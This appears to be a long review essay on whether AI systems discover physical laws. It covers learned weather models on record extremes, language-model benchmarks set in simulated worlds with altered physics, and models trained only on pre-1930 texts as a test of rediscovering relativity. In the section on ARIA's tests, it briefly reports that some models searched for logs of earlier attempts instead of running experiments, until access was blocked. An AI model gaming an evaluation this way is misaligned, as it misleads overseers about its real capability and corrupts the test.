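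The storms in ERA5 obey the law, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the storm's centre. The fully trained copies violated it about as badly as the others, although they forecast storm strength much better. FourCastNet can therefore predict how a cyclone will develop without getting this basic relation right. Sun and colleagues infer that forcing the model to obey the law might not help it with unseen storms.

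### Rain in Dubai and record heat

In April 2024 about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, nearly twice the highest amount for that area in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some with up to 126 mm. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from all such storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

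This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one place to another. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered storms had enough moisture for heavy rain but no heavy rain. Any model fitted to these data would learn that such storms never bring more than 30 mm, even if it could have extrapolated well from unaltered storms.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that learned weather models have trouble with extremes. The study covers every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a point on the map broke the record set between 1979 and 2017, including 162,751 heat records. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model averaged over all weather, but on the records the physics-based model beat GraphCast and two other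 learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record.

Part of the reason may be how developers train these models. If heavy rain is equally likely to fall on either of two towns, a model trained to minimise the squared error will predict half the amount for each. FuXi, another learned model, predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when the outcome was less uncertain. The later forecast exceeded the local record, so the record did not cap the model's forecasts.

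Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, so training pushes them less toward middling predictions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, located storms more accurately than ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. It still underestimated the strongest winds. But once errors in the overall strength of winds and pressures were corrected, FGN and one other model reproduced how wind and pressure vary together. FGN's training scored each quantity at each place separately and never directly rewarded this relationship. The training data included strong cyclones, though, so this doesn't repeat the test on FourCastNet.

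### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Researchers can also use a weather model to explore what-if questions. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) describes four such experiments with Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5, and compares the results with established theory and observations.

They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the model would change this average, so they subtracted that change at every step. If N(x) is the model's forecast from state x, x̄ is the average state and f is an optional push such as extra heating, then

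next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

If x starts at x̄ and there is no push, the atmosphere does not change. Any change after a disturbance must therefore be the model's response to it.

In the hardest test, the researchers lowered the pressure in one region of the middle atmosphere and left the wind unchanged. No real atmosphere looks like this, because wind and pressure adjust to each other. After one hour in the model's forecast, air was flowing towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had sped up and turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. By six hours it flowed around the low almost everywhere, close to the balance that theory predicts. At the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

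In another test, Hakim and Masanam planted weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that would otherwise have grown died away. The model had correctly predicted the effect of removing a cause, though nobody had trained it to do so. The effects of local disturbances also spread outwards at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it.

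They conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics". This is much better evidence about intervention than any of the protein tests provide, and using a forecasting model for such questions without further training is also a form of transfer. But the agreement was mostly qualitative, and they did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. All four disturbances led to ordinary kinds of weather, so these results are compatible with the failure on extreme storms. The model has learned how disturbances of a familiar size grow and spread, which is part of the physics, but this doesn't show that it has learned the general equations, which hold for disturbances of any size.

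Later tests had mixed results. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) inserted observed temperatures into four learned models to see whether the other quantities would adjust. Three captured the effect on the heights of pressure surfaces, and GraphCast did worst. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined how tiny errors grow and how energy moves between large and small scales in four recent models, and called for better physical constraints. Climate is a harder test of how models handle changed conditions. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, found that learned models given the sea temperatures reproduced the climate of 1979 to 2024 as well as a conventional model did. However, some underestimated the warming trend, and the models disagreed under conditions outside their training data.

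### Adding the equations

If a network doesn't learn the physics, its designers can supply some. Google's NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air motion from the standard equations and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. Sun and colleagues, in their cyclone study, warn that such hybrids need thorough testing before anyone assumes they can forecast unseen extremes. The equations for large-scale motion hold for a storm of any strength, but the neural network handles the heat released by condensing water, which drives a cyclone.

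Some protein models are also hybrids. The Boltz models can apply simple physical forces while predicting a structure, for example to push overlapping atoms apart. This prevents one kind of impossible structure, but doesn't establish whether a ligand would bind at all. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structures better than the Boltz models do.

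Alternatively, the learned and physical models can remain separate. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast learned model to predict which simulated storms are about to become extreme, so that researchers can run a slow physics-based model mainly on those. The resulting storms could then become training data. Success with any of these methods would be partly due to the theory people built into them, as with the graph network that led to Newton's formula for gravity.

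### Why a forecaster may not care

Deciding whether to evacuate a coast requires forecasts of a cyclone's path and strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a learned model called WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both a day or more further ahead than the leading operational models, at similar accuracy. Its four-day forecasts, for instance, are about as accurate as their three-day ones. The improvement may extend to strength because its developers also trained it on a worldwide record of past cyclones. Learned models also run tens of thousands of times faster than conventional ones, so forecasters can examine many more possible outcomes.

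AlphaFold 2's predicted structures can be as useful to a chemist as measured ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new ligands that started from either kind of structure. The two approaches found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. The proteins were natural, and AlphaFold predicts natural proteins well. Laboratory tests could also eliminate mistakes.

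Forecasters can't check a forecast against a storm that hasn't happened yet, and the versions of FourCastNet that underestimated Category 5 cyclones gave no sign that their forecasts were wrong. Forecasters therefore have good reason to keep running a physics-based model as well, especially when the weather may break a record. So does a chemist who wants to know what a mutation will do to a drug's binding site, since AlphaFold 3 may return its prediction for the unmutated protein with high confidence.

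## Can language models discover the laws of an unfamiliar world?

A language model may have read the answer to almost any question about real physics. Researchers therefore build simulated worlds with different laws, where the model has no answer to recall and must find the law by experiment.

*NewtonBench* (2025) contains 324 tasks of this kind, made by altering known laws from 12 areas of physics, and reports that 11 language models showed a "clear but fragile" ability to discover the altered laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a little noise in the measurements halved their performance. *PhysGym* varies how much a model is told about the physics in advance, which lets researchers separate what it already knew from what it found out. Wiemann and colleagues object that such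 tests largely settle beforehand which quantities matter, so they built worlds where the model has to work that out too.

### Telling two laws apart

Suppose a fixed particle attracts a movable one. In one world the force is k / r, where r is the distance between them and k is a constant, and in another it is k / r². An experimenter who doesn't know which world she is in can release the movable particle at distance 1 and again at distance 2, then compare its initial accelerations. The second will be half the first if the force falls as 1 / r, and a quarter of it if the force falls as 1 / r².

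Many other experiments would not help her. Repeating the first release a hundred times would measure the acceleration of 12 very precisely, but both laws fit that value with k = 12. Halving the particle's mass doubles its acceleration under both laws. A small change in distance is nearly useless because at distance 1.05 the laws predict accelerations of 11.4 and 10.9, and measurement errors could easily hide the difference.

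Orbits would also distinguish the laws. Setting the acceleration on a circular orbit, v² / r, equal to k / r gives v² = k. Every circular orbit then has the same speed, so one twice as wide takes twice as long to complete, whereas under the inverse-square law it would take 2.8 times as long.

She could still go wrong by considering only these two laws. One of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics has a *screened* force, which fades almost exponentially at long range. The table compares it with three simpler laws, all scaled to equal 1 at distance 1.

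| Distance | 1 / r | 1 / r² | 1 / r√r | Screened force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.0075 |

Someone who measured the force only at distances 1 and 2 would probably conclude that it falls off as 1/r^1.5, where r is the distance. The language model DeepSeek-R1 submitted exactly this law for the screened world. At distance 8, the law gives a force about six times too strong.

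### Twenty-two worlds

Wiemann and colleagues released DiscoverPhysics in May 2026. It has 22 simulated worlds, 11 of them private. The model gets up to 16 rounds, and in each it chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start, and when to measure them. In some worlds it also chooses their charge or mass. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities, with about 5% noise in the positions. The model can also propose a formula and have its constants fitted to the data. The model is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how.

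At the end, the model submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. On new particles, the program's mean squared error must be below 10% of the variance of their paths. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against a scheme written by people, and the explanation must score at least 9 out of 10. A model passes a world only if it meets both standards in the same attempt. Each of the 11 models had five attempts at every world.

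| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

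Of the other five models, one passed a single world and four passed none. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is very large for neighbouring versions. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings and might have done better at higher ones. Both have since been replaced.

The best models consistently failed in worlds where something important was hidden. In one such world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, like the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 suggested hidden particles in any of their ten attempts. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. By contrast, astronomers once proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain only a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit.

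In another world, the fixed particles belong to three types with different strengths, and one type repels. All ten attempts ended with a law that gave every particle the same strength. Twice, Opus 4.7 had worked out from its data that the strengths differed, but discarded that finding as overfitting.

### When prediction and explanation disagree

GPT-5.5 met the prediction standard in 64% of its attempts at the 11 public worlds, compared with 45% for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 passed more of the full 22 worlds because its explanations were more often good enough. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering the law itself.

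One of the paper's examples of accurate prediction with a poor explanation is less clear than it seems. In this world, the force comes from a "fractional" version of the usual equation for gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional equation and didn't recognize that the force weakens more slowly with distance than under an inverse-square law. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with almost perfect predictions.

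*EvoSCM* (2026), which describes a later method tested on these worlds, calls the law here an anomalous power law. These particles move in two dimensions, where ordinary gravity would fall as 1 / r. One fractional version of the equation gives exactly 1 / (2πr²), and 1 / 2π is about 0.159. Qwen3.5 may therefore have found the right formula without knowing the equation behind it, much as Kepler found his third law without a theory of gravity.

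Models also failed at prediction after finding the right law. In a world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly in four out of five attempts. But one test particle flew straight through the centre, where the distance is zero and the formula gives an infinite force. The simulator softens the force there, and GPT-5.5's programs didn't soften it in the same way. Such an error is very weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 had found the law. In five of Opus 4.7's failed attempts, by contrast, its program didn't match its own written description.

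The judge and Opus 4.7 are both Claude models, but simple favouritism is unlikely because the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus 4.7's with budgets of two, four or eight rounds.

### Choosing the experiments

To test whether the models chose their experiments well, Wiemann and colleagues ran the same worlds with starting conditions picked at random. The model still saw the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Opus 4.7 kept improving as it got more rounds, whereas GPT-5.5's explanations hardly improved after the fourth. The models with publicly downloadable weights did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

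Choosing experiments at random is a weak baseline, and a fixed set designed by a physicist would be a better one. Still, two attempts by Opus 4.7 at the same world show how much the choice of experiments can matter. The force there falls as 1 / r, but its strength varies with time t as cos(πt / 2), so it switches from attraction to repulsion and back every four units of time. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 detected that velocities were oscillating, measured for longer and found the period. In the other, it inferred a 1 / r force from the early motion and then measured at shorter and shorter times. The force weakens by only about 1% in the first 0.1 units of time, so these measurements could not reveal the mistake. After five of its 16 rounds, it submitted a force law that didn't change with time.

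Opus 4.7 failed 30 attempts on the public worlds, and GPT-5.5 failed 20. Poor experimental design was the main problem in 8 of Opus 4.7's failures but only 1 of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often failed because it never considered the right kind of law (9 of 20). Opus 4.7 classified the failures itself, so these figures are rough.

### Learning from practice

A model in DiscoverPhysics starts each attempt without the notes on earlier experiments that a scientist would keep. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, June 2026) added such notes. After each batch of attempts, a language model records which strategies worked and which mistakes to avoid, and later attempts begin with the most useful entries.

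The notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's mean explanation score from 0.52 to 0.85 in the DiscoverPhysics world with the oscillating force, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in one with a ring of particles. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the model had 10 rounds instead of 16 and the measurements had 7.5% noise instead of 5%.

More importantly, the practice attempts and the final test used the same law and differed only in their noise, so the notes could contain the answer. Sonnet 5 still had to discover something useful during practice, so the result suggests it can build up knowledge of a world over many attempts. The result doesn't show that practice in one world helps with the laws of another.

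Better evidence of transfer comes from a set of puzzles with ordinary physics, in which the model must place a ball to set off the right chain of collisions. Notes from three easier puzzles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 11% to 44% on a catapult puzzle it had not practiced. But notes such as "drop the ball from lower down for a longer throw" are closer to rules of thumb than to laws.

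### Five worlds with five rules

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a broader test that ARIA, a British agency that funds research, ran in June 2026. ARIA's system, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment with simulated instruments. Albert can run for up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, all unlike those on Earth.

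A model's success in one subject did not reliably predict its success in another. Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

These scores are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world. On DiscoverPhysics, counting the best of three raises Opus 4.7's pass rate from 26% of worlds in a single attempt to 43%. ARIA also didn't penalise wrong rules, so a model could have gained by submitting many guesses, even though a list of mostly false laws is not much use to someone who can't tell which are true.

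ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, but this also means that outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are. Contamination was still a problem in early runs because some models looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, and ARIA had to block access to those logs.

### When nobody mentions that anything is odd

In all these tests, the model is told to look for laws. Real discoveries often begin when someone notices something odd while doing something else. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 12 newer models on this kind of discovery in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), using a system called LongChang. The system places a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, which it can push, throw, hold or use with tools it builds. The prompt describes these actions and otherwise says only "Explore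 freely and report what you learn." Fourteen of the rooms have one altered law each, and one has ordinary physics.

A report counts as a discovery if it states the law correctly, including when it applies and to what, and if the experiments support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, made none.

Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, almost as often as Astra (19.0%). But all its reports included a claim that its experiments didn't justify. Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but usually incomplete. In one room, for example, red balls attract each other with a force that falls with distance as 1 / r². Astra established that the ones it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance. It needed only to repeat the measurement with the balls twice as far apart.

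Some models observed an anomaly but did not investigate it. In another room, a steady force pushes the red ball north, but stops for ten seconds whenever the model pushes or throws anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed the red ball start moving by itself but continued with the tests it had planned. Astra observed the same thing while preparing a collision, postponed the collision, measured the delay and found the rule. In a third room, where balls swap colours when they touch, Astra tested whether each ball might simply be flipping between red and blue by bringing two red balls together. They stayed red, which fits a swap and rules out flipping.

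Running out of turns doesn't explain the missed discoveries. Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 11 of its 100 turns. Astra used about 40, and when Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 500, it still used about 40 and made no more discoveries. Telling Astra that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue raised its discovery rate to 28.6%, so not knowing what to look for was only part of the difficulty.

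The standard is also strict, since the models weren't asked for a complete law. A person told to explore a room might reasonably report only that red balls attract each other. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, marked the reports, and the one successful model also comes from OpenAI. However, the reports from the ordinary room show a real weakness, as more than a third of them claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball went further on it, although the ball was already moving when it was pushed.

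### New theories or familiar forms?

Many of the laws in DiscoverPhysics's simulated worlds are already known in physics. The screened force has the form Hideki Yukawa proposed for the force inside atomic nuclei, and another world has a version of the expansion of the universe. A model trained on physics textbooks could try the forms it knows until one fits. This would resemble SINDy's search through a list of candidate terms, except that the model supplies the list and chooses the experiments itself.

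That is an advance on programs that receive a finished table of data, and physicists also borrow the forms of known laws. The law for the force between electric charges, for example, has the same form as Newton's law of gravity. But the models are still recovering a law, and their search isn't thorough. Astronomy textbooks cover dark matter, yet neither of the two best models proposed hidden particles when its own measurements suggested them.

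Knowledge of familiar physics can also make it harder for models to discover unfamiliar laws. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro written observations from three invented or outdated systems of physics. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so a constant push produces a constant speed. Pushing for twice as long moves an object twice as far, whereas in ordinary physics an object that starts from rest would go four times as far.

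The models had to state the rules and then use them to predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 trials in this world, 6 of 15 in one that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world with altered laws in four areas of physics. There, they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they went back to the ratios of ordinary physics. When Zhang asked them to review their own work, they missed the error in at least two-thirds of the trials that had one. These models could not run experiments that might have exposed the mistake.

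LongChang's laws are harder to find in a textbook. In one room, every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both into the air. A model that discovers this rule can't have picked it from a list of known forces. But the rule is isolated and has few consequences, so it is a poor test of economy. Combining rules made the task harder but didn't produce a theory either. Yang and colleagues built three new rooms from rules that Astra had discovered, including one room with two altered laws, and Astra solved none of them.

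A better test of theory-making would use a simulated world where a few unfamiliar principles govern several kinds of event. The model could experiment on one kind and would then have to predict another. Its explanation would also have to include a quantity that the simulator never outputs.

Such a test would have to stay unfamiliar to the models. Wiemann and colleagues note that models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, which suggests that reinforcement learning could raise their scores. They warn that higher scores would then show improvement on DiscoverPhysics, but not necessarily at scientific discovery in general.

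### How would people do?

Wiemann and colleagues, ARIA, and Yang and colleagues give no scores for people, so we don't know whether passing half the worlds in five attempts is good or bad. ARC-AGI-3's designers, by contrast, checked that people could finish each game. Without such a check, a world may be unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the model. If good physicists also missed the ten hidden particles after 16 rounds of noisy measurements, the limit on experiments would be the more likely problem. Opus 4.7's dismissal of accelerations nearly seven times too large would be much harder to excuse if most of them found the particles.

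It would be useful to test physicists and people who are good at puzzles but know little physics. Both groups would need the same number of experiments as the models and the same help with fitting formulas and writing programs. If the physicists did much better on the screened force but no better on LongChang's colliding balls, that would suggest that knowing the familiar forms explains much of the success on the screened force. For LongChang, people should also get the same vague instructions as the models. They might ignore the red ball too, or see strange laws in an ordinary room.

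## Could a model trained only on old texts arrive at relativity?

A model can't recall the laws of an invented world, but nobody knows how hard those laws would be for people to find. A historical discovery avoids that problem because at least one person made it from the evidence of the time. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he told a conference in New Delhi that one could train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

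### Why the year matters

In 1907 Einstein published the idea that no experiment can distinguish a gravitational field from an accelerating box, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight. A system trained on all texts published through the end of 1911 would have both papers, so it would not have to make the leap that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein four more years, but Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly do that.

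To test for the leap to general relativity, researchers would have to train the model only on texts from before 1907. For special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, the texts would have to stop before September 1905.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already proposed a similar test, and they later worked it out as a protocol with two more colleagues:

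1. The developers submit their system's design and training method.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it, and nothing from after it.
3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve.
4. The system may ask for experiments. A team supplies the results if the techniques of the period would have allowed them.
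5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

This improves on Hassabis's version in two ways. First, the committee makes its choice after seeing the design, whereas developers who know that the question will be general relativity can prepare their system for it, even unintentionally. Second, the system can ask for experiments, so it isn't limited to passive observation, which the causal hierarchy theorem shows is usually not enough.

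### A very high bar

NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was an extreme exception, so a system that matched him would be superintelligent and not just generally intelligent. Benrimoh and his co-authors originally presented their own version of the test as a test of superintelligence. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, "And I mean all." Those include Einstein's abilities, so Hassabis's bar for AGI follows from his definition of it.

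Musk is right that the test is a poor way to compare machines with people. Thousands of physicists could have read the same journals as Einstein, but only he produced the theory (the mathematician David Hilbert came close to the final equations in November 1915, but only after hearing Einstein lecture). Nearly all of the others would have failed the test, although they used theories every day and some of them created lesser ones. If a machine failed, we would therefore learn very little about whether it can use theories or create lesser ones. A pass would be evidence that machines can create theories, whatever we call it.

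### Models trained on old books

The attempt closest to Hassabis's idea is Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from pre-1900 text totaling about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hla asked it about three subjects that led to modern physics: the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal; black-body radiation, the light that hot objects give off; and relativity.

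How much we can conclude from the model's answers depends on how much ordinary science it knows. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-1900 and several other models school-level multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Most questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
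|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models trained on old texts, because the questions are in modern English and some are about modern things. But GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. If a model that can't answer school science questions writes a sentence about light or gravity that sounds like the physics of 1905, the most likely explanation is that it writes fluently and one of its sentences happened to fit.

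Talkie-1930 is considerably more capable. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They mention Hassabis's question, but his test would not work on Talkie, because books of the 1920s explain relativity at length. They suggest testing it on inventions from after 1930 instead, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

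The researchers ran more modest tests. They measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, and it was lower for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also gave a series of models trained on old texts some example programs in Python, a programming language released in 1991, and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. These models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones.

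Every correct program was either one line long or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that has to change only one character also has a fair chance of finding the right change in 100 attempts.

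### Keeping the future out

A model trained on even one good account of relativity can't be credited with discovering it, and such accounts are hard to keep out of the training data. Talkie, a model meant to be trained only on old texts, correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed some of his laws, and it had also picked up the existence of the United Nations. Later text can get in because old books are reprinted with new introductions and footnotes, and because libraries record wrong dates.

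Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may date a volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass for one from before 1913. The same error could ruin a test of whether a model can arrive at relativity by letting Einstein's main papers into the training data, because they appeared in *Annalen der Physik*, a German journal that began in the eighteenth century.

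Modern knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation. GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using answers written by a modern language model, and Talkie was trained with a modern model as its judge. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this contamination by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and rejecting any that contained words not in the source, apart from a short list of common ones.

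It is also hard to check whether a cutoff has kept all later text out of the training data. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about 1,168 events from after 1913, it gave the correct year and details for only about one. But it did so for only 6.2% of events from before 1913, most of which its training texts probably mention. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the texts mention about 16 of them for each one it recalls.

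Measuring a model's surprise at accounts of later events is no better as a check on whether it has seen them in training. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, tested on annals that were compiled after that date and narrate events year by year before and after it. The model's surprise rose for the later years, but so did the surprise of other models of older text, including one trained on a collection that contained the annals.

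### Too little to read

TypewriterLM's corpus has 54 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 300 times as many. Very little of TypewriterLM's corpus is research. The Royal Society's scientific papers make up 0.13% of it, though some of the books are also about science. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie learned mainly from English, while Einstein wrote in German and took his geometry from German, French and Italian mathematicians.

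The text is also full of errors, because software had to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional scans achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on copies typed by people, using the same amount of computing. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

More old text exists, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. ChatGPT was then much worse at physics than later reasoning models, but the training behind those models doesn't require modern knowledge. Developers could reward an old-text model for correctly solving problems from Victorian mathematics textbooks, using a program to check the answers.

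Without some training of this kind, an old-text model may simply repeat the opinions of its time. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking a machine trained in ancient Greece how to land on the moon. It replies that nobody can, because the moon is a god. Similarly, a model trained on texts up to 1900 should answer "the ether" when asked what carries light waves, since nearly every physicist said so. That answer would show only that the model had learned to continue the texts of 1900, not whether it could find a better answer if it had to.

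### Questions that give away the answer

It is difficult to question the model without helping it. In their protocol, Benrimoh et al. warn testers not to highlight facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight. Yet one of their own examples is to ask a system with the knowledge of 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's theory predicted this effect, and nobody measured it until the 1930s. A physicist asked in 1904 why moving clocks run slow would have learned the most surprising part of special relativity from the question.

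The photoelectric effect shows how little help a model needs. In 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light frees more electrons from a metal but doesn't give each electron more energy, which depends on the light's colour. A model trained on texts from before 1900 can't have read this, so the experimenter has to put it in the prompt. But picking this fact out of everything physicists knew in 1905 is already a good part of making the discovery. If the model is then asked what the result implies about light, it may well reply that light comes in separate portions.

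It could also have got that reply from Newton, who thought light consisted of particles, as a great many old books mention. Einstein's claim was more exact. Each portion of light has an energy h × f, where f is its frequency and h is a constant, and an electron uses up a fixed amount W in escaping from the metal. The most energy it can have left is

E = h × f − W.

For sodium, the minimum energy needed to free an electron, W, is about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres therefore leaves a freed electron with at most 0.80 electronvolts, and ultraviolet light of 300 nanometres leaves it with at most 1.83. Suppose the experimenter gives the model these two results and asks about 250 nanometres. Einstein's formula for the photoelectric effect gives 2.66, while a straight line through the two results, plotted as energy against wavelength, gives about 2.35. A model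 that only produces statements about particles of light has no way to choose between these two predictions.

### Marking with hindsight

People who know a theory tend to read it into vague statements. The English mathematician William Clifford suggested in 1870 that matter might be nothing but changes in the curvature of space. He had no equations for this idea and did not connect it to falling bodies. A model trained on Victorian science could repeat it, and an examiner who thinks of general relativity as "matter curves space" might still be very impressed.

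Numbers help here as well. According to general relativity, light that just grazes a body of mass M and radius R bends by the angle

θ = 4GM / (c²R),

where c is the speed of light. For the Sun this is 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's prediction of 1911, based on the accelerating box, was half as large, and the German astronomer Johann Soldner had published nearly the same smaller angle in 1804 by applying Newton's theory to particles of light. "Gravity bends light" is therefore compatible with Newton, with the unfinished theory and with the finished one, while 1.75 arcseconds rules out the first two.

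The number of attempts matters too. If each of a model's answers has a 1% chance of containing a sentence that sounds like Einstein, someone who reads 300 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A report that prints only the best sentence is nearly worthless as evidence.

### Disguising the discovery

Modern models reason far better than models trained only on old texts, so some researchers use a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues initially described a test that recasts landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terms. Their full study (2025) used recent machine learning papers instead.

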